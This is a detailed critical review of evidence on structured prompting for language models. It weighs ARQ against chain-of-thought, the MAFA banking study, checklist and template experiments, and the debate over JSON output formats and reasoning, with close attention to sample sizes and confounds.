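Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.3 points, so the interval runs from about −0.2 to 8.4 points, which just includes zero. The data favour ARQ, but a test of this size could produce such a gap even if the two methods were equally good. ARQ's lead over no reasoning is more certain, with an interval from 4.0 to 13.2 points under the same assumption.

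Assuming independence makes the interval too narrow, because five runs of one scenario are not five independent tests. Karov and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token, between 0.05 and 0.15. At such low values a model tends to give similar answers each time, so a scenario that fails once will probably fail again. If all five runs always agreed, each version would effectively have 87 results instead of 435, and the interval would widen to between −5.5 and 13.7 points. Even the interval for the lead over no reasoning would then include zero. The correct intervals presumably lie between these and the ones that assume independence.

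Results for each scenario could make the estimate much more precise, or show that it depends on only a few scenarios. All versions faced the same scenarios, so a researcher could subtract one method's pass rate from the other's within each scenario, which removes variation due to scenario difficulty. Suppose ARQ passed one extra run in each of 18 scenarios and the methods tied on the rest. The paired interval would run from 2.4 to 5.9 points, which would be good evidence of a broad if modest advantage. The published totals would be the same if all 18 extra passes came from four scenarios, but the interval would then run from 0.1 to 8.2 points, and ARQ's lead would depend on those four conversations.

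### What else differed between the versions

The worked examples favoured ARQ. Every prompt included examples of good outputs, which the developers had refined in response to failures with real customers. The ARQ examples showed the queries with their answers filled in, while the chain-of-thought examples showed only the final response. In the original chain-of-thought method, by contrast, Wei and colleagues put worked reasoning in the prompt for the model to imitate. The model still reasoned, as its 180 to 405 tokens per call show, but it had no examples of good reasoning about guidelines. A fairer comparison would give chain-of-thought the same examples with their reasoning written out in prose.

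ARQ's message generator also had a stage for checking and rewriting its drafts. Karov and colleagues describe this stage as an optional part of ARQ and mention no equivalent for chain-of-thought. It could easily explain part of ARQ's success at avoiding invented services, but a developer could also ask for a draft, a check and a revision in ordinary text. The guideline proposer has no such stage, and ARQ used fewer tokens there than chain-of-thought, so neither revision nor length can explain its lead, which was only about four runs.

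ARQ's designers had probably seen the test scenarios before. Karov and colleagues used Parlant's own test suite, and among their limitations they call for larger tests on scenarios "that were not used during ARQ development", which implies that at least some of the 87 were. They write that they took care to keep the queries general instead of fitting them to the test cases. But a team that sees which scenarios fail, improves its schema, and then tests on the same scenarios will tend to overestimate how well the schema works elsewhere, even if it never writes a query for a particular case. Karov and colleagues do not seem to have put the same effort into the chain-of-thought prompt.

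All three researchers work for Emcie, which makes Parlant and promotes ARQ as one of its strengths, so they have an interest in the result, but also a reason to have built a method that works. They made the scenarios, criteria and code public, so others can check them. Using a language model as judge is less of a worry here than in many studies, because criteria such as whether a reply offers a 10% discount leave little room for interpretation. But Karov and colleagues don't report how often the judge agreed with human graders, and because the whole result depends on 18 runs, a few wrong judgements could change it noticeably.

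The experiment never separated ARQ's questions from the JSON syntax, which is its most important limitation as evidence about JSON. No version answered ARQ's questions in prose, and none put open-ended reasoning in a JSON field as a deliberate comparison. Karov and colleagues call the chain-of-thought reasoning free-form, but they don't specify whether the output around it was JSON. It may well have been, because Parlant's software needs a score for each guideline and arguments for each tool, so even the version without reasoning had to end in something a program could read. If all three versions returned JSON, the experiment compared specific questions with open reasoning inside a similar format, and ARQ's lead is not evidence for JSON. If only ARQ returned JSON, the questions and the syntax changed together. Karov and colleagues put example prompts for all three versions in their online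 repository, and these would show which versions used JSON.

### Repeats and later versions

No one appears to have independently repeated the test since Karov and colleagues published their paper in March 2025. They mention preliminary work suggesting that the results hold for other models, but don't present it. On the repository page for *Parlant*, Emcie advises developers that models that are too small tend to give inconsistent results, so GPT-4o's scores may not carry over to smaller, cheaper models. They may not carry over to reasoning models either.

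An independent replication would be useful because other prompting methods have fared badly when retested. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on replication experiments with seven models, including GPT-4o, and techniques such as chain-of-thought, emotional appeals and telling the model to reread the question. The study did not test ARQ, and it covered prompts meant to improve reasoning in general, whereas ARQ's queries address known failures of one application.

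Parlant has changed considerably. Its developers released versions 3.1 to 3.3 between January and March 2026, according to their blog, *Conversation Engineering*. A "guideline matcher" has replaced the guideline proposer and sorts guidelines into six categories, including one for guidelines the assistant has already applied. Parlant's *guideline matching* page describes separate prompts and queries for each category, which the system runs in parallel batches. Several more specialised schemas have thus replaced the single long one above.

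The message generator's schema is now much shorter. In the example from Parlant's *Message Generation*, the model restates each guideline, notes how it will follow it, sets "addressed_in_response" to true, and then writes the message. Because the model sets this field before the message exists, the field can only record an intention and can't serve as a check. The depth of reasoning also depends on how critical a guideline is. The most critical guidelines get their own fields, and the system may regenerate the reply if the reply breaks one, while the least critical appear only in a list.

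Parlant still justifies ARQ with the same scores of 90.2%, 86.1% and 81.5%, which come from the earlier design, on both its page on messages and its overview of the engine. Neither page includes newer scores. The new design might do better, since its developers have had more time to find weaknesses, or its shorter schema might have lost some accuracy in exchange for speed. On the page on messages, Parlant also describes ARQ as using "slightly more tokens", which is hard to reconcile with the old message generator's 596 tokens against 330, though it may be true of the new one.

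### The JPMorgan Chase annotation study

The closest thing to outside evidence comes from *MAFA* (Hegazy, Rodrigues and Naeem, May 2025), a paper by a team at the bank JPMorgan Chase. It describes a system that matches customers' messages to the bank's frequently asked questions (FAQs). The messages average 4.3 words and are often unclear. For "lost deb", the system should find the FAQ on locking a debit card. The system chose from 533 FAQs, and the team tested it on 839 messages that human experts had already matched.

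MAFA (multi-agent framework for annotation) runs all its agents on GPT-4o. One agent analyses the customer's message and may add related terms, and four others each propose up to five FAQs. These four differ in whether they see the answers to the FAQs and whether they first narrow the list using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. A judge agent then produces the final ranking. The full system put the right FAQ first for 35.5% of messages, compared with 27.0% for the best single agent.

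Hegazy and colleagues based their agents' prompts on ARQ. Each of the four that propose FAQs fills in these fields, in this order:

- the customer's message, repeated
- an analysis of what the customer wants
- the main banking category
- for each proposed FAQ, its title, a relevance score from 0 to 100, and the reasoning
- overall confidence, followed by an explanation of it
- a clarifying question, if confidence is not high

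This design is much looser than Parlant's. The analysis and the category come before the choice of FAQs, so they can inform it. But the reasoning about each FAQ comes after its score, and the explanation of the confidence rating comes after the rating, so neither can affect the result it is supposed to support. No field repeats an instruction, although Hegazy and colleagues cite the ability to remind the model of key instructions as a reason for using JSON.

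The chain-of-thought prompt they print for comparison lacks more than the JSON, though they describe it as otherwise similar. The ARQ-style prompt includes instructions to give security concerns priority, to match questions about account access to entries on authentication, and to judge relevance by three listed criteria. The chain-of-thought prompt omits these and only includes instructions to think step by step about the customer's intent, find the best FAQs and rank five of them with reasons. A difference in results could easily come from the missing banking advice.

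The May paper has no results for that prompt. Its tables compare the full system with single agents and with simpler search methods. Its ablation study removes one component at a time: the judge, some of the agents, or the different examples given to each agent, but never the structured prompts. The increase from 27.0% to 35.5% is therefore evidence for using several agents and a judge. It doesn't show whether ARQ helps, because the single agents also used it.

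Only a longer paper from October 2025, also called *MAFA*, gives a figure for the prompt alone. Hegazy and colleagues report there that in deployment, JSON-based ARQ prompts lowered the hallucination rate from 8.3% with free-form chain-of-thought to 5.2%. This reduction of more than a third is in the same direction as Emcie's finding about invented services.

This figure is hard to give much weight because it appears in a section on lessons learned, without a table, a sample size or a definition of hallucination. The task is to choose from a list, so "hallucination" could mean naming an FAQ that doesn't exist or reading too much into an unclear message. The sample size matters because the rates are low. If each rate came from 839 messages, as in the team's earlier test, an interval calculated the same way as those for ARQ's scores would run from 0.7 to 5.5 points. With 200 messages, it would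 run from −1.8 to 8.0.

Even if the reduction is real, the instructions in the prompts could have caused it, rather than the structured format. Hegazy and colleagues write that structured prompts helped most with ambiguous messages such as "10101", which might be a postcode, an account number or an error code, because the prompts forced the agents to resolve the ambiguity explicitly. But the agent that analyses messages before the others see them also has instructions about such cases. Its prompt, printed in the October paper, uses "10101" as an example of a message to leave unchanged and forbids the agent to introduce topics that the customer didn't mention. Hegazy and colleagues don't specify whether the chain-of-thought version had these instructions, which could reduce hallucinations in any format.

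Other numbers in the October paper conflict, which is another reason for caution about a figure with no supporting data. The paper gives the average response time as 650 milliseconds in one passage and 20.5 seconds in another. It gives the cost as $0.003 per query in one place and $0.034 per thousand queries in another, an almost ninetyfold difference. The text dates the deployment to May 2025, but the table of its effects covers January to October 2024.

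The October paper also overstates the original evidence. It says ARQ improves task adherence by 15–25% and reduces hallucinations by up to 30% compared with free-form reasoning. Karov and colleagues reported neither figure. They found an improvement over chain-of-thought of 4.1 points, or about 5% in relative terms, and gave no hallucination rate. The 30% is close to the reduction in failed runs of all kinds that can be calculated from their totals.

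## Experiments with questions and checklists in other tasks

The ARQ experiment couldn't separate the effect of its questions from the effect of its JSON syntax. Other experiments come closer to doing so, because they either add a checklist or template to a prompt without JSON, or keep the JSON the same and change only the guidance. Most of them also make the model write more or take more steps, so extra computation could explain many of the gains.

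### Free-form reasoning can lower instruction adherence

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested 15 models on two sets of instructions. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on each other, so a model that breaks one can also fail those that depend on it. The models answered either directly or with a chain-of-thought prompt that told them to think step by step about the constraints and conditions.

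These are some of the results, as percentages of constraints satisfied:

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, chain-of-thought | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
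| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |

Chain-of-thought lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models and ComplexBench scores for all 14. The median loss on IFEval was 5.9 points among the 13 models whose scores the paper lists. In Parlant's scenarios, however, chain-of-thought scored 4.5 points higher than no reasoning. The results may differ because the tests use different kinds of rules. IFEval's ban on commas always applies and needs no interpretation, while an assistant in Parlant's scenarios has to work out whether to repeat an offer it has already made.

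Li and colleagues read all the IFEval outputs and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench. Reasoning tended to help with formats and exact wording. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to end a cover letter with a set phrase and nothing after it. It added a full stop when it answered directly, but left it out when it first wrote that the phrase had to come last. Reasoning tended to hurt when a model focused on content and neglected a simple rule, or broke a rule by adding something helpful.

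One failure counts against the idea that restating a rule protects it. The model had to repeat a request for a hotel advertisement in full and use no commas. Its reasoning named both rules and noted the tension between them, but its answer broke the second rule by repeating the request's last sentence, which contains a comma. When the model answered directly, it left that sentence out and passed. Asking which rule should take priority might have helped more than restating both, but Li and colleagues didn't test task-specific questions.

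Scoring errors may also account for some of the measured harm. In another failure, the model wrote an Italian haiku without commas, but the scorer marked it as breaking the no-comma rule because the reasoning before the poem contained commas. Li and colleagues write that they scored only the answer, so this case may be an exception. If such errors were common, the true loss is smaller than the table shows.

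Their explanation is that reasoning draws attention away from the constraints. They had GPT-4o mark the constraint tokens in each prompt, then measured how strongly two small models attended to those tokens while writing the answer. For layer *l* of the model, the measure is

$$\beta^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

where *A* is the set of answer tokens, *C* is the set of constraint tokens, and *a* is the attention weight from answer token *t* to constraint token *j*. In most cases β was lower with chain-of-thought, and on average it fell further where reasoning lowered the score than where it raised it.

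The fall in attention alone proves little, because attention weights add up to 1 at each step and any text between the prompt and the answer will take a share. If the reasoning restates "no commas", the model can also attend to the restatement instead of the original, which the measure doesn't count. The gap between the cases that reasoning helped and those it harmed is better evidence, though it is still only a correlation.

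Li and colleagues tried four remedies. The one most like ARQ was self-reflection, in which the model uses a second call to check whether its answer meets every constraint and revises it if not. On IFEval, self-reflection beat plain chain-of-thought for 11 of 14 models and beat answering directly for 7 of the 13 models listed, including Qwen2.5 7B, which rose from 63.6% to 74.3%. On ComplexBench, it lowered the scores of 10 of 14 models. An explicit check can thus help with simple rules, but it requires another call and can lower scores when the rules are complicated.

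Putting corrected examples in the prompt helped some models and badly hurt others. Llama 3.1 70B's score on IFEval fell from 77.3% to 44.5%. The other two remedies used reasoning only for some instructions. In one, the model decided when to reason, and in the other, a trained classifier did. The classifier gave the most consistent improvement over chain-of-thought, but it usually only brought scores back to about their level without reasoning.

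The losses were small for models with a built-in reasoning phase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.4 points lower on IFEval with its reasoning mode on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3, a related model without a reasoning phase. R1 and V3 also differ in training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) instead compares the same model with its reasoning phase on and off. It reports that errors on IFEval shift between types of constraint, so the model can break some rules more often even when its total score is stable.

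Telling a reasoning model how to reason may not work well either. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave six open reasoning models instructions about either their reasoning or their answer, and all six followed the instructions about reasoning significantly less well. A developer who wants such a model to answer particular questions might therefore do better to ask for the answers in the visible output, though *ReasonIF* did not test that.

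### A checklist for counterintuitive instructions

Ye, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Outputs in Prompt Engineering*, compared prose and JSON versions of a similar analysis. They used Inverse IFEval, a set of 1,012 instructions that go against habits models acquire in training, such as instructions to give deliberately wrong answers or to write code without comments.

All three prompts made the model analyse the instruction before responding. The basic prompt had it sort the instruction into conditions, questions, requirements and length. The JSON prompt had it write a similar analysis as a JSON object, then address each part in prose. The checklist prompt had it list every requirement as a separate item, respond, and then mark each item "Y" or "N". DeepSeek V3.1 scored 43.8% with the basic prompt, 54.2% with JSON and 60.4% with the checklist.

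This is only weak evidence that questions work better in prose than in JSON, because the prompts differ in what they ask as well as in format, and the sample was tiny. The paper gives the sample size as 32 in some places and 40 to 48 in another, and the scores fit 21, 26 and 29 correct answers out of 48. If those counts are right, the checklist's lead over JSON is three answers, with a 95% interval from about −13 to 26 percentage points. The "Y" and "N" marks can't explain the lead, because the model writes them after its response.

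Ye and colleagues then compared the checklist with the bare instruction on a larger set. The gains were 20.7 points for DeepSeek V3.1, 7.6 for o3 Pro (on fewer questions), 6.1 for Qwen 3 32B, 4.2 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report an average gain of 10.06 points, which is the sum of the five gains divided by four; dividing by five gives 8.05.

No version used free-form chain-of-thought, so the study can't show whether the checklist beats reasoning in general or whether any extra writing would have helped as much. Ranking rules by importance, as Parlant now does, may lower scores. When the checklist labelled requirements as critical, important or secondary, Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell from 77.1% to 68.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.0% to 67.5%. These samples were also small, and each drop probably amounts to four or five answers.

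### A free thinking step and a guided one

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) describes a test that kept the JSON the same and changed the guidance. The "think" tool is a function that only logs what the model writes. Its JSON schema has one open text field for reasoning, called "thought", and no questions. The model can call the tool at any point in a task, for example after looking up a booking.

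Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, in which a model serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. For the airline tasks, one version of the prompt also told the model to use the tool whenever it received new results, before acting or replying. The model was told to list the rules that applied, check that it had all the required information, verify that its plan complied with the policy, and check the results for errors. The prompt included two worked examples, on cancelling a flight and booking one with checked bags.

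| Configuration, airline tasks | Average success | Tasks solved in all five trials |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking step | 33.2% | 10% |
| "Think" tool, no guidance | 40.4% | 10% |
| Extended thinking (built-in reasoning phase) | 41.2% | 16% |
| "Think" tool with checklist and examples | 58.4% | 34% |

(The post's text gives slightly different figures, 57.0% for the guided tool and 37.0% for no thinking step.)

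The guidance added 18 points while the tool's syntax stayed the same, so JSON can't be the cause of the gain. More reasoning isn't a sufficient explanation either. According to Anthropic, extended thinking is more comprehensive than what the model writes in the tool, yet it scored about the same as the unguided tool and 17 points below the guided one. Of the results in this section, this one best supports the idea behind ARQ, that telling a model what to check matters more than giving it room to think.

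Several things changed at once, however. The worked examples contain facts from the airline's policy, such as bag allowances and limits on payment methods, which could help even without a checklist. The instruction also told the model when to think, so the model may have used the tool more often. Anthropic calls the prompt "optimized" but doesn't say whether it tuned the prompt on the same tasks it used for scoring. It did not try the same guidance with extended thinking or in ordinary prose, so we don't know whether the tool was needed.

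The test was also small. There are 50 of these airline tasks, and 24 have known faults such as incorrect answer keys or contradictory policies, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. The scores are consistent with five trials of each task. If all 250 trials were independent, the interval for the 18-point gain would run from about 9 to 27 points. If the five trials of a task always agreed, it would run from −1 to 37. The unguided tool's 7-point lead over no thinking step could be due to chance even if all the trials were independent.

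On τ-bench's retail tasks, the tool without guidance scored 81.2%, compared with 78.3% for no thinking step and 77.0% for extended thinking. Anthropic attributes the tool's success without guidance to the simpler retail policy, but didn't report results for a guided version. It found no benefit from the tool where the model had few constraints to follow. In a later note on the post, Anthropic recommends extended thinking over the tool in most cases because extended thinking has improved.

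### A plain-language template for reading code

The most detailed test of a template for harder reasoning comes from Meta. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked whether a model can judge what code does without running it. In their main task, the model receives two patches (sets of changes to a program) and decides whether the program's tests would give the same results with both. It can take up to 100 steps, such as opening a file or searching for a function.

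In the free-form version, the model explains its thinking however it likes and answers yes or no. In the other, it fills in a template. Shortened and reworded, the template runs:

```
DEFINITION  Equivalent patches give the same result on every test.
PREMISES    Patch 1 changes [what, where]. Patch 2 changes [what, where].
            The tests look for [behaviour].
EACH TEST   Patch 1: [pass or fail], because [trace of the code].
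            Patch 2: [pass or fail], because [trace of the code].
            Results: [same or different]
PROOF       [A test that tells the patches apart, or why none exists]
CONCLUSION  [Equivalent or not equivalent]
```

The template uses no JSON, and no software enforces it.

One pair of patches came from Django, a framework for building websites, which had a bug in how it wrote years before 1000 with two digits. These are the lines that differ:

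```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]    # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)       # patch 2
```

For the year 476, both patches seem to give "76". Patch 1 pads the number to "0476" and keeps the last two digits, while patch 2 takes the remainder after dividing by 100. With free-form reasoning, the model concluded that the patches were equivalent. With the template, it had to trace what each line would do in the test, so it looked up `format`, which patch 1 calls. Python has a built-in function of that name, but the Django file defines its own, which expects a date instead of a number, so patch 1 crashes.

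The template has no field about redefined functions, but it required evidence for a claim, and the model found the problem while collecting that evidence. Unlike ARQ's queries, which each target a failure the designer already knows about, the template may therefore be useful for mistakes that nobody foresaw.

Ugare and Chandra also applied templates to finding the faulty lines in Java programs and to answering questions about code:

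| Task | Model | Free-form | Template | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 difficult patch pairs | Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10.1 → 28.2 |
| 200 patches against a reference | Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% | 19.7 → 37.8 |
| 200 patches against a reference | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% | 20.7 → 43.2 |
| 90 Java bugs, found within five guesses | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% | not given |
| 90 Java bugs, found within five guesses | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% | not given |
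| 15 questions about code | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% | 10.8 → 19.7 |
| 15 questions about code | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 17.6 → 25.3 |

The gain on the 170 pairs is unlikely to be chance, with an interval from about 3 to 18 points. The percentages imply that 100 pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. With the template, Opus got 15 more of the equivalent pairs right but only three more of the others. The Django case is therefore not typical, since the gain came mostly from ignoring differences that didn't matter rather than from finding hidden ones.

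Sonnet's results contradict Ugare and Chandra's description of the template as consistently helpful. On the Java bugs, Sonnet's first guess was right slightly less often with the template (16.7% of bugs) than without it (20.0%). On the questions about code, its score hardly changed, going from 84.2% with free-form reasoning to 84.8% with the template in the paper's table. The paper's text gives the free-form score as 85.3%, which would make the change a slight loss. Even Opus's gain on these questions is uncertain, because there were only 15 of them.

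A template can also make a wrong answer more convincing. One question was whether a program needed a certain check for a missing folder. With the template, Opus traced five functions, found a case where the folder name could be empty, and concluded that the check was necessary. It missed that code further on already handled that case.

### How much of the gain is extra work

On the 170 pairs, the template nearly tripled the number of steps, so it may have worked only by making the model do more. The 200-patch test gives some evidence against this. Opus scored 86.0% when it judged the patches in a single call without seeing the rest of the program, and 87.0% when it could explore freely, which took about 20 steps. With the template, it took about 18 more steps than that and scored six points higher. Sonnet's results on the questions about code also suggest that extra steps alone don't explain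 the improvement, since it took 44% more steps with the template and gained almost nothing.

For some of the Java bugs, Opus received all the relevant code at once and answered in a single call, so the number of steps was the same with and without the template. It found 55.6% of these bugs within five guesses in free form and 63.9% with the template. The percentages fit 20 and 23 bugs out of 36, a difference of only three. The template probably still made the answers longer.

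Free-form runs had the same limit of 100 steps and stopped long before reaching it. The template's main effect may therefore be to keep the model from stopping early, in which case the questions help by making it do extra work. To separate the effect of the questions from that of the extra work, a researcher could tell the free-form model to keep checking until it had taken 28 steps, or run it three times and take the majority answer. Ugare and Chandra did neither, so their results show that the template helps some models on some tasks, but not how much of the benefit comes from its questions.

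### Plans and questions that the model writes itself

*Self-Discover* (2024), in which a model writes a JSON-like plan and then fills it in, includes a comparison of this kind. Zhou and colleagues gave the model 39 general pieces of advice, such as breaking a problem into smaller parts. In three calls for each type of task, the model chose the relevant pieces, reworded them to suit the task, and turned them into the plan.

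| Task | GPT-4, direct | Chain-of-thought | Self-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 58% | 75% | 81% |
| Choosing which story character to help (T4D) | 51% | 52% | 85% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 70.5% | 71% | 73% |

The pattern was the same with Google's PaLM 2-L, where Self-Discover beat chain-of-thought by 7, 29 and 8.5 points. On two of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer each problem ten times with chain-of-thought and took the most common answer. Self-Discover still did better with one call per problem, so answering repeatedly with chain-of-thought did not make up for the lack of a plan. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Self-Discover's prompts and outputs are longer than those of a single chain-of-thought call.

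These results favour a tailored plan over both free-form reasoning and repeated attempts, although the models are old and the repeated-attempts test covered only two tasks. They say little about JSON, because the plan's content and its layout changed together. Accuracy rose after each of the three planning calls. The last call introduced the JSON-like layout, but it also turned general advice into specific steps. (Gunasekara and Ratnayake later compared JSON plans with prose ones directly.)

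The mathematics results show that a model with a good plan, or set of questions, can still make mistakes in following it. Zhou and colleagues judged 87.5% of PaLM 2-L's plans for these problems to be correct, meaning that a human expert could solve the problem by following them. About three quarters of the failures came from calculation errors.

*SQuARE* (Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt without JSON. The model writes three questions about the topic, answers them briefly, and then answers the original question. The researchers tested this at Intel Labs on 200 factual questions sampled from each of three datasets, with Wikipedia passages included in the prompt.

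| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87.5 → 88.5 | 90.5 → 92.5 | 92.7 → 96.7 |
| HotpotQA | 26.5 → 31.5 | 31.0 → 33.5 | 46.7 → 46.7 |
| ASQA | 21.9 → 26.6 | 24.8 → 28.8 | 31.9 → 31.7 |

Each cell shows the chain-of-thought score on the left and the SQuARE score on the right. Both Llama models improved with SQuARE on all three datasets, while GPT-4o improved on only one. With 200 questions, a 5-point gain has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the Llama models' consistent improvement is more informative than the size of any one gain.

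Fleischer and colleagues also varied the number of questions, which roughly tests whether extra computation drives the result. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten questions instead of three, its score rose by 1.5 points on TriviaQA, stayed the same on HotpotQA and fell by 1 point on ASQA. Having it summarise what it had learned before answering lowered the score on all three datasets. So SQuARE's gains, if they are real, don't simply grow with the amount of text. This supports reasoning queries only indirectly, because the model wrote its own questions instead of answering ones designed to prevent a known failure.

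### Templates for medical diagnosis

Doctors already use standard headings to organise a case, so diagnosis is a natural test for templates. Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM’s diagnostic capabilities*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 radiology quiz cases. The model did better when it first sorted each case under headings such as history, symptoms and examinations than when it diagnosed in one step. But the template also added a stage of work, so the improvement may not have come from the headings themselves.

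*Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (2024), an earlier study, is less encouraging about accuracy. It prompted GPT-4 to imitate how clinicians reason and mainly found that the model could do so without losing accuracy. The benefit it claims is an explanation that a doctor can inspect.

Letting a model reason before it answers can help even without specific questions. *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection* (2025) describes models that detect complications around surgery and return their findings as JSON. The researchers added an open "think" field where the model explained its diagnosis before giving it. Detection improved significantly for several general-purpose models, while reasoning models gained little. Both versions used JSON, and the new field asked no detailed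 clinical questions, so the improvement probably came from reasoning before answering, which reasoning models already did.

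## The 2024 study of JSON and reasoning, and the reanalyses of it

Most of the checklists and templates above add questions without JSON. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, published in August 2024, Tam and colleagues instead used a JSON schema with one open field for reasoning, one for the answer, and no task-specific questions. They reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to follow a format, and that stricter formats generally caused a larger decline. Two reanalyses attributed much, but not all, of the decline to other causes.

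The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and a later version added GPT-4o mini. These models are now old, were small or cheap even in 2024, and have no separate reasoning phase.

### Four conditions and seven tasks

In the free-text condition, Tam and colleagues prompted models to reason and then write a phrase such as "The final answer is". The other conditions were two-pass generation, a format instruction that showed the two JSON fields, and JSON mode, the strictest, which ran through function calling for OpenAI's older models. The researchers wrote three task descriptions and three versions of each format request, and averaged the scores over the nine combinations.

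Three tasks tested reasoning. GSM8K consists of math problems. In the last-letter task, the model joins the final letters of four names. In shuffled objects, it follows a series of swaps, such as dancers changing partners, and picks the letter of the option that describes the end state. The four classification tasks were choosing a patient's diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases (DDXPlus), sorting financial texts, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, and labelling stereotypes.

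These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Task | Model | Free text | JSON instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last letters | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last letters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last letters | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
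| DDXPlus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |

Two-pass generation scored about the same as free text for most models, since both start from the same reply.

The effect of a JSON instruction was less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests. The study compared JSON with free text for five models on three reasoning tasks, which gives 15 comparisons. JSON scored lower in ten, and by more than 10 points in seven of those ten. It scored higher in the other five, mostly on the shuffled objects task, where Claude 3 Haiku scored 36.6% with free text and 49.3% with JSON.

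JSON improved scores on DDXPlus. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode narrows the range of possible answers. That may partly explain Gemini's 84.9%, but instructing the models to use JSON, without enforcing it, raised the scores of all five.

### A last-letter item with the answer first

Take the names Ian, Peter, Bernard and Stephen, whose last letters give NRDN. A model that fills in the reasoning field first might write:

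```json
{
  "reason": "Ian ends in N, Peter in R, Bernard in D, Stephen in N.",
  "answer": "NRDN"
}
```

When the model reaches "answer", the four letters are already in its output, and it only has to copy them. With the fields the other way round, the output might be:

```json
{
  "answer": "NRNN",
  "reason": "Ian ends in N, Peter in R, Bernard in D, Stephen in N."
}
```

Here the model had to answer with all four letters before working any of them out in writing. This is hard to do in one step because a model processes a name as one or a few tokens rather than letter by letter. The reasoning is correct, but it comes after the answer and so can't change it.

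GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.8% on the last-letter task in JSON mode, but it always wrote the answer first, so the score measures answering without reasoning. In their discussion, Tam and colleagues blame the wrong field order for the large JSON-mode drop on reasoning tasks in general, but in their abstract and conclusion they attribute the decline to format restrictions. These are different problems, because a developer can fix the field order and still use JSON.

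Their later test of GPT-4o mini supports this reading. By then OpenAI offered constrained decoding, which kept the fields in the right order.

| Task | Free text | JSON instruction | JSON mode | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Last letters | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |
| Shuffled objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |

Constrained decoding, the strictest method, scored higher than both of the looser JSON methods on every task, the opposite of what the paper's general claim predicts. It scored 2.9 points below free text on GSM8K, 1.1 below on shuffled objects and 3.0 above on last letters. The free-text scores varied with the wording of the prompt by about as much as these differences, or more.

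### The reply from .txt

The company .txt, which sells tools for structured generation, published Will Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*, on 20 November 2024. Kurt called the study's conclusion "fundamentally flawed" and reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B.

One complaint was that the prompts were unequal. After describing the last-letter task, the JSON-mode prompt that Kurt found in the study's published data contained only the instruction "You must use the tool", with no mention of JSON or any field names. The missing instructions are a good explanation for Llama's 7.6%, but they don't explain the results in the format-instruction condition, where the prompts specified the two fields and otherwise closely matched the free-text ones.

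Kurt also objected to how Tam and colleagues extracted the final answer from each free-text reply. They used Claude 3 Haiku and called this a "perfect text parser". On one set of recorded Llama replies, the score was 35% with a strict search for "answer is" followed by four letters, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a more flexible search that Kurt wrote. The strict search had rejected replies such as "The answer is e-S-S-E".

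The choice of reader can even reverse the result. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, reused the study's prompts but required a fixed phrase before the answer. Gemma 2's free-text score on last letters was then 9.3%, compared with 56.8% in the original study. Its score with a JSON instruction was 39.0%, so JSON was either 18 points worse than free text or 30 points better, depending on who read the free text. (Nguyen and colleagues label the 39.0% "constrained", but it is identical to the original study's score for an instruction with no enforcement.)

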